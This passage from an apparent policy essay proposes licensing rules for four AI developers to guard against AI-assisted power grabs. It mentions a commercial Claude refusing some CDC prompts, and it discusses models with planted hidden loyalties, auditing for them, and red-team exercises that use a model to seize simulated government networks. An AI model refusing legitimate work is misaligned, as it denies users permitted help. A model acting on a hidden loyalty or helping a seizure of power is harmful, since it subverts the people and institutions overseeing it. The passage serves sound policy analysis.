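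Developers would also have to train their models to follow the ban. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude on military systems, and cannot change or switch off a model once the military has it, so its contract limits depended on the department's good faith. Training a model to refuse illegal orders would remove that dependence, but the model might also refuse legitimate orders. In 2025 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem, but the appeals court later accepted such refusals as evidence of a risk. A law that required refusals would need to bar the government from penalizing companies that comply.

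Someone outside the department should be able to check what happens. The version of Claude for national security users already records a risk score for each prompt, although Anthropic can't read the scores. A license could require every developer to build the same kind of record into its models, and a separate law could require agencies to show it to an inspector whom the agency's head can't dismiss.

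Auditors looking for hidden loyalties would need the weights and training data, since the fourth team in the experiment by Marks and colleagues had neither and failed. If audits caught 80% of hidden loyalties, each company's risk in the earlier example would fall from 10% to 2%, and the chance that at least one of four was subverted would fall from 34% to 8%. Using one audit firm for all four would create another common cause of failure, because the firm could miss the same kind of loyalty at every company. Each licensee should therefore have at least two auditors, and no auditor should examine every company.

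Congress and the courts should have AI as capable as the president's, so that they can check official claims and defend their own networks. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced a deal to supply all three branches. But the agency answers to the president, and it suspended Anthropic's models on its own platform as soon as Trump gave his order. Congress and the courts would be safer with their own contracts with at least two suppliers.

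Existing whistleblower laws may not cover someone who finds a hidden loyalty in a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks in terms of deaths and property damage and doesn't mention seizing power. A license could protect employees who report hidden loyalties or illegal orders, whether to the regulator or to Congress. This protection will become less useful as AI does more of the developers' research, because fewer people will see how a model was built.

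The power to revoke licenses needs the most protection against abuse. Congress could give it to a commission whose members serve fixed terms, but the Supreme Court has limited Congress's ability to shield agency heads from dismissal, as in a 2020 case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A safer rule would require the agency to prove its case to a judge before a revocation took effect. The agency could still suspend dangerous training for, say, 14 days without a court order, but it could not use a suspension to punish a company for refusing a contract.

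The Pentagon dispute also suggests how to draft such a law. The law should define the grounds narrowly, because two words separated Anthropic's win from its loss. The official who assesses a danger should not also be negotiating a contract with the company. Courts should cancel any decision that skips the required steps, even if following them would have led to the same result.

### Four may be too few or too many

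Supporters of open development would say that four companies are too few, because a president could pressure four chief executives in one meeting. If each company has a 90% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one holds out is 34% with four companies and 88% with 20. But adding companies also raises the chance that at least one is subverted. If each has a 10% chance of being subverted, the chance of at least one subverted company among 20 is also 88%. Open-weight models would give Congress, state governments and newspapers AI that nobody could switch off, but plotters could use the same models, which would probably not be the newest.

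Others would say that one well-guarded project is safer than four ordinary companies. Forethought lists possible checks on such a project, including openness about its capabilities and limits on its rights to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media. If these checks cut the project's own risk of subversion from 10% to 3%, its total risk, including the common cause, would fall from 14.5% to about 8%. Four licensees would then be safer only if one subverted company had less than about an 8% chance of succeeding against the others.

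Forethought doubts that such checks would hold. It also expects a single project to grow close to the government, because there is only one president and officials can pay attention to only so many companies. The Pentagon dispute supports this concern. Anthropic could refuse, speak publicly and sue because it was a separate company with its own rights and customers. The head of a government project who refused the same order could be fired, and the project would probably have no right to sue.

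Some defenders of the Pentagon see Anthropic's refusal as a threat to democratic control. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the department faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company that could switch off an army's AI whenever it disagreed would also be dangerous, although Lin found that Anthropic had no such ability. These concerns are a good reason for Congress to set the limits, but a weaker reason to let the president set them alone.

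### What would settle the matter

Exercises could help show whether subverting one company is enough for a coup. One team would use a licensee's best model to try to take control of a simulated government's networks, while defenders used the other three companies' models. If the attackers won three times in ten, four licensees would be about as risky as the unguarded single project in the earlier example. The exercise would test hacking much better than it would test whether soldiers and officials would obey whoever controlled the networks.

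The regulator could test whether the companies are independent by sending all four models the same disguised requests for help with an illegal seizure of power. If each model complied 10% of the time and the failures were unrelated, all four would comply with about one request in 10,000. If all four complied with ten requests in 1,000, that would indicate a shared weakness. Auditors could also plant a hidden loyalty in a copy of each company's model and see how many other auditors found it.

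No exercise can show how companies respond to real threats from their own government. The next dispute over a contract term would provide better evidence, especially if officials pressed several developers at once and some lost business by refusing. Anthropic's appeal also matters. If courts let an agency treat a company's refusal of a contract term as a security risk, and a licensing law let the agency revoke a license on the same grounds, the four companies would no longer be independent on anything the government cared about.
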